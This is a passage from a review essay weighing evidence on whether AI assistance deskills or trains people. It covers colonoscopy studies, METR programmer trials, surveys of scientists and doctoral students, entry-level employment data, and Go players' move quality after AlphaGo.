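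The difference between stock and formation may also explain some of the mixed results among professionals. Contractor and Reyes cite work by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones. Experts may learn from a good draft because they can tell what is good about it. Heidari and Mohseni would expect this, and it would make the training years the riskiest time to hand work to an AI.

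### From an hour in the laboratory to a research career

The tests cover only part of the capacity for discovery. Researchers set the questions, and most have known answers. Debugging comes closest to testing whether people can judge an answer, and the Argentine business problem to testing whether they can work out what is wrong in an unclear situation. None of these experiments tested whether people could think of a question worth asking, choose between two lines of research or decide that a surprising result was an artefact.

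These experiments are also very short. Most gave people AI for between 10 and 35 minutes, and even Bastani and colleagues' experiment covered only one school term. We can't multiply the effect of an hour by the number of hours in a career. Someone who learns a fifth less from each of 200 assignments because they use AI ends up a fifth behind. If they notice and correct the problem after ten assignments by using AI differently, they end up only 1% behind. An experiment with one assignment would give the same result in both cases.

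The lack of longer experiments can lead people to use short ones as evidence of long-term effects. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examines records from competitive programming and finds that newer cohorts practise differently, in a way consistent with help from AI. The paper acknowledges that the records alone can't show that AI caused the change, so it cites Shen and Tamkin's experiment as causal support. That experiment makes the explanation more believable, but it covered only an hour's work with one library, so it can't show how years of AI-assisted practice affect elite programmers.

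The best evidence so far on longer periods is observational. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, studied ALEKS, an online mathematics platform owned by McGraw Hill, where several of them work. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students solve by manipulating a plot on the screen. Over nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, college students' study time on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems.

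On supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the same period. (The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a 25% fall would take a student from a 60% chance of being right to about 53%.) On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. AI use at home would push the two results in opposite directions, but a change in the curriculum or in the students probably wouldn't. The size of the decline is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2% to 44%. Rismanchian and colleagues took the study times and the test results from different sets of records and didn't observe who used AI, so they can't show that the students who saved time were the ones who learned less.

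The kind of AI is changing too. Every experiment described here used a chatbot or something simpler, and people had to ask for each piece of help. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses from agents that carry out a whole programming task, because people would take even less part in the work. That seems likely for the skill of writing code but is less clear for the skill of judging it, since someone who directs several agents may spend most of the day reading their work and looking for mistakes.

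## Skills of experienced doctors, programmers and scientists at work

In most experiments that withdrew AI, people had used it for less than an hour, often to learn something new. Experienced professionals learned their skills before AI was available, so those skills could erode, and many have now used AI for months or years. But employers rarely take AI away to test them, and patients, projects and workloads tend to change along with the tools. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, because some clinics have switched AI on and off.

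### Colonoscopy in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen to help doctors find adenomas.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy in late 2021. The system switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with those from AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience. They found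 adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due entirely to chance.

The fall was very uneven:

| Centre | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, on days without AI | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
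| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large falls at Centres 1 and 3 could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually good period to be followed by a more ordinary one. That would explain why the best centres fell furthest. It doesn't easily explain the overall fall, because unlucky centres should then have improved, and none did. But a few doctors strongly influenced the result. The rate for the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

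A bigger problem is that the patients changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 diagnostic examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. People from a waiting list may have fewer adenomas to find. The researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60, and the decline remained. They couldn't adjust fully for the reason for the examination, which was missing for more than a third of patients. They also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't check whether doctors rushed. The doctors weren't necessarily busier, since the extra patients may have filled appointments that would have gone to screening.

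When doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% without AI a few months earlier. If AI had harmed only their unaided performance, we would expect the AI-assisted rate to be above 28.4%. The doctors may have become less attentive even with AI on, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the difference may be due to chance.

Lack of practice is not a good explanation either. The doctors did only 18% fewer examinations without AI in the second period than in the first, though the researchers excluded the first 100 at each centre after AI arrived. Someone with 28 years of experience seems unlikely to lose much skill that way in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused when it is off. Such a change could still harm patients, but it might disappear once doctors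 stopped expecting help.

### A trial in Norway found no lasting loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tested what happens when AI is removed entirely. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The team counted examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. This measure needs no laboratory analysis but depends on doctors' estimates of size.

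| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept more than half of their gain mostly because the mix of doctors doing the examinations changed. Three of them did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase, and those three had found fewer polyps than the others from the start. The other four found polyps in 37.5% of examinations before AI and 38.8% after its removal. When Pedersen and colleagues accounted for who did each examination, they found no significant change.

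They found no significant change among the experienced doctors either. The odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI than before it, with a 95% interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. At the lower end, the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp would fall from about 28% to 23%, so a moderate loss is still possible. The interval excludes a fall in the odds as large as the Polish one, which was 31% after adjustment.

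The lack of change in the less experienced group may not be a good sign, because their last phase came about 17 months after their first, and doctors at that stage might be expected to improve with practice. The trial had no comparison group without AI, so it can't show whether they learned less than they would have without it. Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after their first 300 colonoscopies, which would make it less likely that this group missed a large improvement.

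Pedersen and colleagues think the two results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. On this view, the Polish decline was real but temporary. The change in Polish patients could also account for much of the difference. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. Over three years, though, doctors could have improved for other reasons.

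*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians, the Polish one. Together with the Norwegian trial, this makes the case for lasting skill loss among experienced doctors look weak. A temporary lapse in attention is more plausible, and it would matter most in clinics where AI is usually on but sometimes fails.

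### Programmers who felt faster than they were

METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, reports two trials with experienced open-source programmers. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 programmers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%). The programmers overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points, so they believed it was saving them roughly a fifth of their time.

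That slowdown finding is now out of date because the tools have improved so much. It still matters that the programmers misjudged themselves, since many claims about AI's effects on professionals rest on self-reports.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning programmers (range 38% less to 9% more) and 4% for the new ones (range 15% less to 9% more). The true saving was probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others declined to take part. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed programmers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

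The refusals to work without AI are poor evidence of deskilling. One programmer compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which suggests a preference for AI more than an inability to work without it. Some programmers may also have refused because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

Even a perfect trial of this kind couldn't detect skill loss, because it compares assisted and unaided work at the same moment. Suppose a task takes a programmer 10 hours alone and 8 with AI, a saving of 20%. After two years of relying on AI, the same task takes the programmer 12 hours alone and still takes 8 with AI. The measured saving has grown to 33%, but only because the programmer has become slower without AI. Budzyń and colleagues raise the same concern about medical trials, where AI may look more helpful than it is because unaided detection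 has declined. Telling whether the tools have improved or the users' skills have declined requires tracking unaided performance over time on comparable tasks.

### Current estimates of speed

METR's more recent work measures how fast people work with AI, so it doesn't fill this gap. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot measures how much better the newer model is as an assistant, not what the participants could do alone.

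METR also spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even if the estimate is right, it does not show whether the staff's skills improved, declined or stayed the same.

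Surveys give larger numbers that are harder to trust. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and doctoral students, how AI had affected their work. The median answers were that AI made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording. Speed can increase more than value because AI greatly speeds up some unimportant tasks, such as building an elaborate dashboard that would have taken a researcher days by hand and that the project didn't need. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who reported gains of at least 10 times on two or more measures of value. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change.

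Self-reports can also drift as people forget what work was like before AI. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers a survey by the software company Atlassian, in which the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week dropped from 68% to 26% in a year. The drop is surprising because the tools got better over that year. Developers may be spending more time correcting AI's output, or the two surveys may have reached different people. Some developers may also have got used to working with AI and stopped counting the time it saves.

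*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of 300 million work events, such as code updates and calendar entries, from 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. AI raised coding productivity by more than it raised firms' software output. When firms used AI agents, code review, in which colleagues check each change before accepting it, held up the work. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

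This is mildly reassuring about judgement, since reviewers were evidently still finding things to object to, but it doesn't show that they were finding everything. If AI doubled the number of errors from 100 to 200 and the share reviewers caught fell from 80% to 60%, they would send back more changes than before (120 instead of 80) but also miss more errors (80 instead of 20).

### Scientists with more hypotheses than they can test

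Checking is also taking up more of scientists' attention. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK for *AI in Science: Early Insights*. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Of those surveyed, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection.

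The survey recruited people through online panels, which may over-represent frequent AI users, as Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. The seven hours are also the respondents' own estimate, and METR's programmers got that kind of estimate badly wrong. The reports about bottlenecks are more believable, because a scientist can see a queue of untested ideas but has to imagine a week without AI to estimate the hours.

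A backlog grows whenever ideas arrive faster than people can test them. If a laboratory can test 10 hypotheses a month, and AI raises the number it thinks of from 10 to 14, it will have 48 untested hypotheses after a year. It will make no more discoveries than before unless it gets better at choosing which 10 to test. This fits the model of Agrawal and colleagues, in which a weak stage of research limits the gains from improving the others.

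It is unclear what the backlog of untested hypotheses means for scientists' ability. Scientists may be posing more good questions, AI may be supplying the questions, or scientists may have become worse at discarding weak ideas. A shrinking backlog would also be ambiguous, since it could result from faster testing or from fewer ideas. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the survey didn't look at the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. An independent panel could rate a sample of untested ideas from before and after a laboratory adopted AI, without knowing which were which.

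Codreanu also told Hall that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the time they save checking its output. For someone who saves seven hours a week, that is more than an hour and three quarters. Checking is practice at judging answers, so it might preserve the skill that people would lose according to the erosion argument, though time spent checking is a poor guide to how well people check.

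*Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI paper (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more expertise, which suggests that they accept answers to harder requests less readily. They probably check more often than the chats show, because they may also test answers in the laboratory or look up sources elsewhere.

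Liao and colleagues also found that scientists exploring a new direction often asked AI to propose what to investigate, but when developing a specific research question, they usually brought their own idea and asked AI to refine or criticise it. Luo Tao's worry about AI-suggested topics therefore applies more to exploring a new direction, while Chen Xi's good experience resembles developing a specific question. About half of Codreanu and colleagues' respondents said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, even though most also reported broader and more ambitious research agendas. AI suggestions could produce both effects by making unfamiliar fields easier to enter while steering people towards the obvious questions in them.

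A widely cited paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers reported that AI greatly increased discoveries at a large materials laboratory, but MIT disowned it in May 2025, saying it had no confidence in the data or the findings. The paper can't be used as evidence for or against AI's benefits to scientists.

### Worries about skill, and work in unfamiliar areas

Surveys show that many professionals are uneasy about AI, but they don't measure skill. Issues in Science and Technology's *Charting a Course for AI in Science* cites a 2025 survey of researchers worldwide in which 58% used AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier, while only 27% felt adequately trained in them. Among American respondents, 22% expected AI to improve the quality of their work. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* (2026) surveyed lung specialists in several countries about the risk of losing skills.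 Such surveys can identify the skills specialists think are most at risk, which should be tested first. But the METR trial suggests that people will misjudge changes in their own performance, and they could err in either direction.

Staff at AI companies have been among the heaviest users of AI tools. Huang and colleagues surveyed 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic in 2025. Staff described taking on tasks outside their usual expertise, but some also worried about losing deeper technical skills or the ability to supervise AI's work. The same person might become competent in more areas while growing rusty in the one they trained in.

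Whether unfamiliar work adds to people's ability depends on what they would have done otherwise. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, experienced programmers learned less about a new library when they had AI, but all of them had to use the library. At work, many people would never attempt an unfamiliar task without AI. Suppose 2 of 10 database engineers would have learned to build web pages without AI, and would have scored 80% on a test of that skill. With AI, all 10 build web pages, but they score only 50% when they take the same test without AI. The two who would have learned anyway end up less skilled than they would have been, while the other eight gain some skill. The company also has ten people producing web pages that they can only partly check.

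## How new researchers are trained and whether they reach independence

Unlike experienced professionals, people now training as researchers are learning with AI at hand, so the main risk for them is never-skilling. They learn mostly through apprenticeship. A doctoral student works on real problems with an experienced researcher for several years, starting with routine tasks and gradually taking over the decisions.

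Hao and colleagues found this progression in scientists' own statements of what they contributed to papers. Junior scientists mainly ran experiments and analysed data. The proportion of conceptual work, such as coming up with ideas and writing, rose during their junior years and reached at least 60% by the time they led projects. These findings don't show whether the routine work prepared them to lead or was just what laboratories needed newcomers to do. If it was just what laboratories needed, AI could spare newcomers years of drudgery.

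### What routine tasks teach

A student who debugs a program gets better at knowing where to look for errors. Reading fifty papers for a literature review teaches the student which kinds of evidence tend to hold up, and analysing data shows how much a result can change when a few odd measurements are treated differently. AI can produce the code, the review and the result without the student learning any of this. Castellacci and colleagues warn that AI may give more people access to the products of research without giving them the ability to do research.

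Drafting is a more disputed case. In The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind*, the science writer Tim Requarth describes working on the aims page of a grant proposal. The plan seemed clear until it had to be written down, and what felt like a wording problem turned out to be a flaw in the reasoning. Requarth also considers the objection that writing isn't special, because people find gaps in their ideas whenever they have to put them into a form that others can inspect. If so, a student who lets AI draft the page but has to defend the plan at a laboratory meeting may lose little.

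Requarth doubts that people can follow the obvious advice to give AI only the drudgery and keep the effort that teaches them something. A writer may be stuck because they are tired, because they can't find the right words, or because they don't yet know what they think. Only the last kind of struggle is useful, but all three feel the same at the time. Requarth describes a Harvard experiment in which people had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, or wait for it. These designs made people less likely to rely on the AI uncritically, but people gave the most effective ones the lowest ratings.

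Castellacci and colleagues think that copying a language model's answers is the rational choice for a doctoral student with few resources and no guidance from their institution. They cite two experiments by Lehmann and colleagues (2025) in which access to a language model did not change, on average, how well people learned to program. Those who had the model write solutions covered more material but understood less of it.

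Samsonau and Pearce (2026), in *The Research Guide*, describe *cognitive apprenticeship*, in which an expert makes their own reasoning visible, supports the learner's attempts, and then withdraws the support as the learner improves. Withdrawing support is part of teaching research well, but an ordinary chatbot will usually give as much help in the fourth year of a doctorate as in the first. Developers could build a chatbot that gradually gives less help, though students would have to be willing to use it.

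### What doctoral students hand over

Most doctoral students say they are uncomfortable giving AI some parts of their work. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (Angelini and Lyrvall, 2026) analysed a *Nature* survey of 3,785 doctoral students in science and medicine in 107 countries. The students rated their comfort with using AI for five research tasks, and the paper used a statistical method to group students with similar patterns of answers.

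| Group | Share | Attitude to using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Division of labour | 44% | Fairly comfortable for tracking and summarising literature, much less so for writing, data work and designing experiments |
| Status quo | 34% | Uncomfortable for every task, though less so for literature |
| All-purpose | 16% | Comfortable for every task |
| Undecided | 7% | Often answered "don't know" |

The largest group seems to want to protect the work that makes someone an author, but is willing to hand reading over to AI, and reading is how students learn to judge other people's evidence. Angelini and Lyrvall found no evidence that attitudes differed between students in their first two years and later-year students. The survey measured comfort, not behaviour or ability, and its respondents chose to take part. It ran in May and June 2025, when 53% of respondents used AI for their research at least weekly,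 and students may feel differently now.

Students say they use AI for much more than reading when they write a thesis. *Generative AI Use in Professional Graduate Thesis Writing* (2026) reports a survey in which 79 of 83 respondents on professional graduate courses had used it. Of those users, 78.5% had used it to draft or rewrite text, 62% to develop research questions or claims, and 61% to analyse data. 73% called it an editor that helped them organise their thinking, and 34% described it as "a tool that writes for me". These answers don't show how much of the writing students handed over, because "draft or rewrite" covers both correcting a sentence and producing a chapter. Saved drafts of the theses would give a better estimate.

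*A Grey Literature Review of Graduate Students' Research Practices and Skills* (de Freitas, Alves and colleagues, 2026) screened 1,383 Reddit posts and analysed 54 discussions related to computing research. The discussions covered coding more than writing. Commenters mostly objected to accepting AI's output unchecked, not to using AI, and one warned that "you can't outsource the struggle and still get the skill". Some wrote the code that determined whether their results were correct themselves and left the rest to AI. Others thought it acceptable to delegate only what they could do and check themselves. That rule is sensible, but it would stop beginners, who are probably the most tempted to delegate, from delegating almost anything. People who post about such problems may be unusually worried about them or unusually affected by them.

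Some supervisors have seen trainees use AI to produce work without fully understanding it. *Generative AI in Publishing* (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026) reports a discussion among journal editors at a statistics conference in August 2026. Paul Albert, who co-edits *Statistics in Medicine*, described postdoctoral researchers who brought back plausible material from AI but couldn't explain it when questioned. Lan Wang, a former co-editor of the *Annals of Statistics*, had met doctoral students who used AI skilfully without fully understanding the methods behind its answers.

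These reports are the most direct evidence that students using AI can produce research without learning from it. But they are only a few recollections, and even before AI, some students couldn't explain what their statistical software had done. To find out whether the problem has grown, supervisors would have to ask many students similar questions and compare the answers of those who used AI with the answers of those who didn't.

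AI can also make it harder for supervisors to see what a student needs to learn. *In which generative AI interferes with scientific training* (2026) is by a scientist who used to edit trainees' drafts line by line. Since last year, more of the manuscripts have arrived already polished by AI, and finding the sloppy logic takes about twice the effort. A clumsy paragraph used to be a clue that the student was confused. If the supervisor misses the confusion, even a student who would welcome help with it doesn't get any.

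In October 2026, *Nature*'s careers team held an hour-long online panel on whether AI is eroding doctoral students' critical thinking and analysis skills. Research POP's commentary on the event, *How can PhD training use AI without outsourcing independent thought?* (2026), suggests looking at what students can explain after they have used an AI tool. Examples include whether they can check its references or notice that a convincing answer doesn't address the research question.

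### Oral examinations without AI

An oral examination is a natural way to ask such questions. Yulin Hswen, another editor on Yan and colleagues' panel, uses oral examinations, debates and direct questioning in a university course to check that students can defend their work without AI. De Freitas and colleagues found a report that one university now requires an oral examination at the end of the degree.

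The questions affect what the examination measures. Students can rehearse an explanation of their own thesis, even one that AI wrote for them. They can less easily rehearse for an unfamiliar result that may or may not contain an error. The setting also matters. Piotrowska (2026), in *AI's fluency is eroding students' intellectual confidence*, relays a colleague's account of postgraduate applicants who asked for online interviews, glanced to the side and gave very polished answers. The colleague concluded that several were reading AI's output.

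Some people who understand their work well will do badly in an oral examination because they are nervous or speaking a second language. Mark Glickman, who chaired the editors' panel, raised a similar objection to making authors defend papers in public. In a few of the comments that de Freitas and colleagues analysed, students with dyslexia or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) said AI gave them access to research work. Such students may need a different format, such as written answers in a supervised room with their usual reading aids.

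These errors matter more for judging one student than for following a whole group. Suppose 20 of 100 students don't understand their work, and the examination fails 90% of them but also 10% of the students who do understand. It fails 18 of the first group and 8 of the second, so nearly a third of the 26 failures are unfair. If the number who don't understand later rises to 40, it fails 36 of them and 6 of the others, or 42 in total. The increase from 26 to 42 would show that something had changed, if the examiners kept the same standard and the students were otherwise similar.

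### Other indicators of independence

Universities and researchers already collect other figures that could show whether newcomers become independent, but each can mislead:

| Indicator | What an improvement might mean | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| People entering doctoral study | Research is attracting and admitting more newcomers | Some enter because other jobs are scarce, and they may learn little |
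| Junior members per team | Newcomers have more places to learn | The same people may appear on more papers, or do nothing but run AI tools |
| Years to leading a project | People become capable sooner | Teams may be smaller, or institutions may promote people before they are ready |
| First independent result | A person can pose and answer a question without a supervisor | AI may have supplied the question, the answer or both |
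| Oral examination without AI | A person can explain and judge research | Examiners may be lenient, and students may have rehearsed |

The first independent result comes closest to what a doctorate is for. A paper without the supervisor's name used to be fair evidence that the author could work alone, but with AI available it may only show that the author no longer depends on the supervisor. Authorship customs also differ between fields. Laboratory heads often stay on their former students' papers for years, while many mathematicians publish alone early. Of the five, only the oral examination directly tests unaided performance.

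### Smaller teams and faster promotion

The best-known figures on teams and promotion come from Hao and colleagues. Papers that used AI methods averaged 1.99 junior authors (people who had not yet led a project), 31% fewer than the 2.89 on other papers. They averaged 3.58 established authors, only 11% fewer than the 4.01 on other papers.

AI may be doing work that junior scientists used to do. But the AI-method papers come from different kinds of projects, and a computational project may always have needed fewer people than a clinical trial. The number of juniors per paper also doesn't show how many junior positions there are. Suppose a laboratory has six junior members who write two papers a year in groups of three. If AI lets them write three papers in groups of two, the average falls from three juniors per paper to two, but the laboratory still trains six people.

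Junior scientists who used AI methods took an average of 7.33 years to lead a project, compared with 8.70 years for the others. Hao and colleagues counted someone as leading a project the first time they were the last author on a paper, the place that usually goes to the head of the team. They fitted a curve with a constant yearly rate of promotion, λ, which gives

average wait in years = 1 + 1/λ.

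Among people who would eventually lead a project and had not yet done so, about 15% of AI users became leaders each year, compared with 12% of the others (corresponding to rates of 0.158 and 0.130). AI users were also more likely to ever become leaders (45%, compared with about 40%), though the statistical evidence for this difference is weak in some disciplines.

Faster promotion needn't mean greater ability. Part of the gap could come from team size. If authors were listed in random order, each member of an average AI team of 5.57 people would have an 18% chance of being last, compared with 14.5% in an average non-AI team of 6.90. The order isn't random, but a smaller team has fewer senior people who could be listed last. Institutions also reward output, and AI users published about three times as many papers a year. They may have been promoted because they published more, or because departments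 wanted people with AI skills, without being better at posing questions or judging answers.

People who took up AI may also have been different from the start. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and found that AI users still published more and received more citations. This makes the comparison fairer, but people with similar early records may still have differed in ambition or in the quality of their supervisors. It is also unclear whether AI use came before leadership, because Hao and colleagues classified scientists by whether they had published an AI-method paper, which could include people who first did so after becoming leaders. Someone who leads a team early and stays in research for decades also has more chances to publish such a paper.

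To know how each career ended, Hao and colleagues left out everyone still publishing after 2022, so we can learn almost nothing about language models from these career figures. The cut-off could also create part of the gap. Someone who started publishing in 2012 and stopped by 2022 can't have waited more than about 10 years to lead a project, while someone who started in 1985 could have waited more than 30. AI methods became much more common over the period, so AI users probably started later on average, and the cut-off would remove more of their long waits.

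### Entry-level jobs

Some future researchers learn their first skills in junior jobs, particularly in software. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came mainly from slower hiring, not more departures.

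Data on software employment and job advertisements show the same trend. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites data showing that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen about 20% from its late-2022 peak by September 2025. In May 2026, US advertisements for entry-level jobs were down 7.5% from a year earlier, while those for senior jobs were up 14.7%. People with at least ten years' experience made up 30% of applicants for entry-level jobs, so newcomers may have even fewer openings than the number of advertisements suggests.

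It is less clear that AI is responsible. Employers often stop hiring before they lay anyone off, so an ordinary slowdown in these occupations could also hurt young workers most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the gap when they excluded technology companies and allowed for exposure to higher interest rates. But the gap shrank when they accounted for each occupation's education requirements, and it is smaller in national surveys. Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the decline.

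Remote work is a serious rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in entry-level employment, because it makes junior staff harder to train. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes research by Lambert and Schindler on hiring in four countries, in which remote work explained the fall better than AI did. The two are hard to separate, since jobs that people can do from home also tend to be jobs that AI can do (the correlation was 0.7). Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap they found remains after they account for remote work, but *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites a study of workers aged 20 to 29 in which the link with AI was no longer statistically significant after accounting for remote work and a recession.

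Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent US graduates in summer 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. The payroll results could still be right, because a graduate who hoped to become a programmer but works in a shop counts as employed. That graduate still misses the practice a programming job would have given.

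None of these figures counts doctoral places. A shortage of junior jobs may push more people into doctoral study, while cuts to research funding reduce how many students universities can admit, so enrolment could rise or fall regardless of how AI affects training. Comparing fields would help isolate AI's effect. Suppose a funder cuts every field's budget by 10%, and new doctoral students fall from 100 to 90 in a field that uses little AI and from 100 to 80 in one that uses it heavily. If the fields would otherwise have changed alike, the cut accounts for 10 of the 20 places lost in the second field, and AI may account for the other 10. It would also help to check whether fewer people applied or universities offered fewer places.

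Funding cuts may sometimes result from AI itself. Castellacci and colleagues warn that governments may reduce research budgets if academics show that AI can do much of their work. Chu (2026), in *In an AI era, PhDs will be more important than ever*, expects society to highly value trustworthy people who can keep up with the machines and direct them. If both are right, research training could become more valuable while fewer people get it.

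### How AI could widen entry

The case for AI is strongest for people who would otherwise get little help. Non-native English writers posted more papers after they adopted language models, and editing that once required a fluent colleague is now available to almost anyone. Good research mentoring is also scarce. Samsonau and Pearce note that about 175,000 school students a year enter fairs linked to a single international science competition. They also note that the guidance these students get depends on individual teachers, and that access to it depends more on wealth and connections than on talent. Samsonau and Pearce want trained human guides to fill the gap. Until there are enough guides, a student with no mentor might learn a good deal from an AI that explains methods and criticises plans.

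If a student without a mentor uses AI, their progress should be compared with what they would have learned on their own, not with what someone learns in a well-run laboratory. AI could therefore hold back some well-supervised students and still increase the number of people who become capable researchers. There is little evidence yet on the size of either effect. Experiments in which AI helped people learn have mostly used set topics or exercises, whereas a research mentor also has to help with problems that nobody has solved.

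Access to good AI is unequal too. Members of Yan and colleagues' panel said that well-funded universities may pay for advanced systems while independent researchers rely on weaker free versions, and one had the same worry about researchers in developing countries. AI could also help more newcomers write papers while making those papers harder to publish. Castellacci and colleagues cite a simulation by Jiang (2025) in which early adopters of AI gained at first, but acceptance rates fell for everyone as submissions rose, and junior academics at less prestigious institutions lost most. Hswen expects overwhelmed editors to fall back on authors they already know.

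## What happened to human ability in Go, chess and mathematics

Unlike most researchers, professional Go and chess players are regularly tested without AI. They train with programs that play far better than any person and then compete without them, so each tournament game measures unaided performance, assuming cheating is rare. Mathematicians are not required to work without AI, and they have had less time to adjust to it because it began solving famous open problems only in 2026.

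### Go players improved after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021 to find out whether people played differently after that match. It used only the first 60 moves of each game, where earlier work suggested that people learned most from AI.

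They scored each move with KataGo, a later program that also plays better than any person:

decision quality = 100 − (winning chance after KataGo's move − winning chance after the player's move).

If KataGo's move would give the player a 55% chance of winning and their own move gives 52%, their move scores 97. Average move quality changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. After adjustment for the player and the stage of the game, a typical move was about 0.6 points better than before. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if the gains simply add up, they are worth about 18 percentage points of winning chance against an opponent who plays as people did before.

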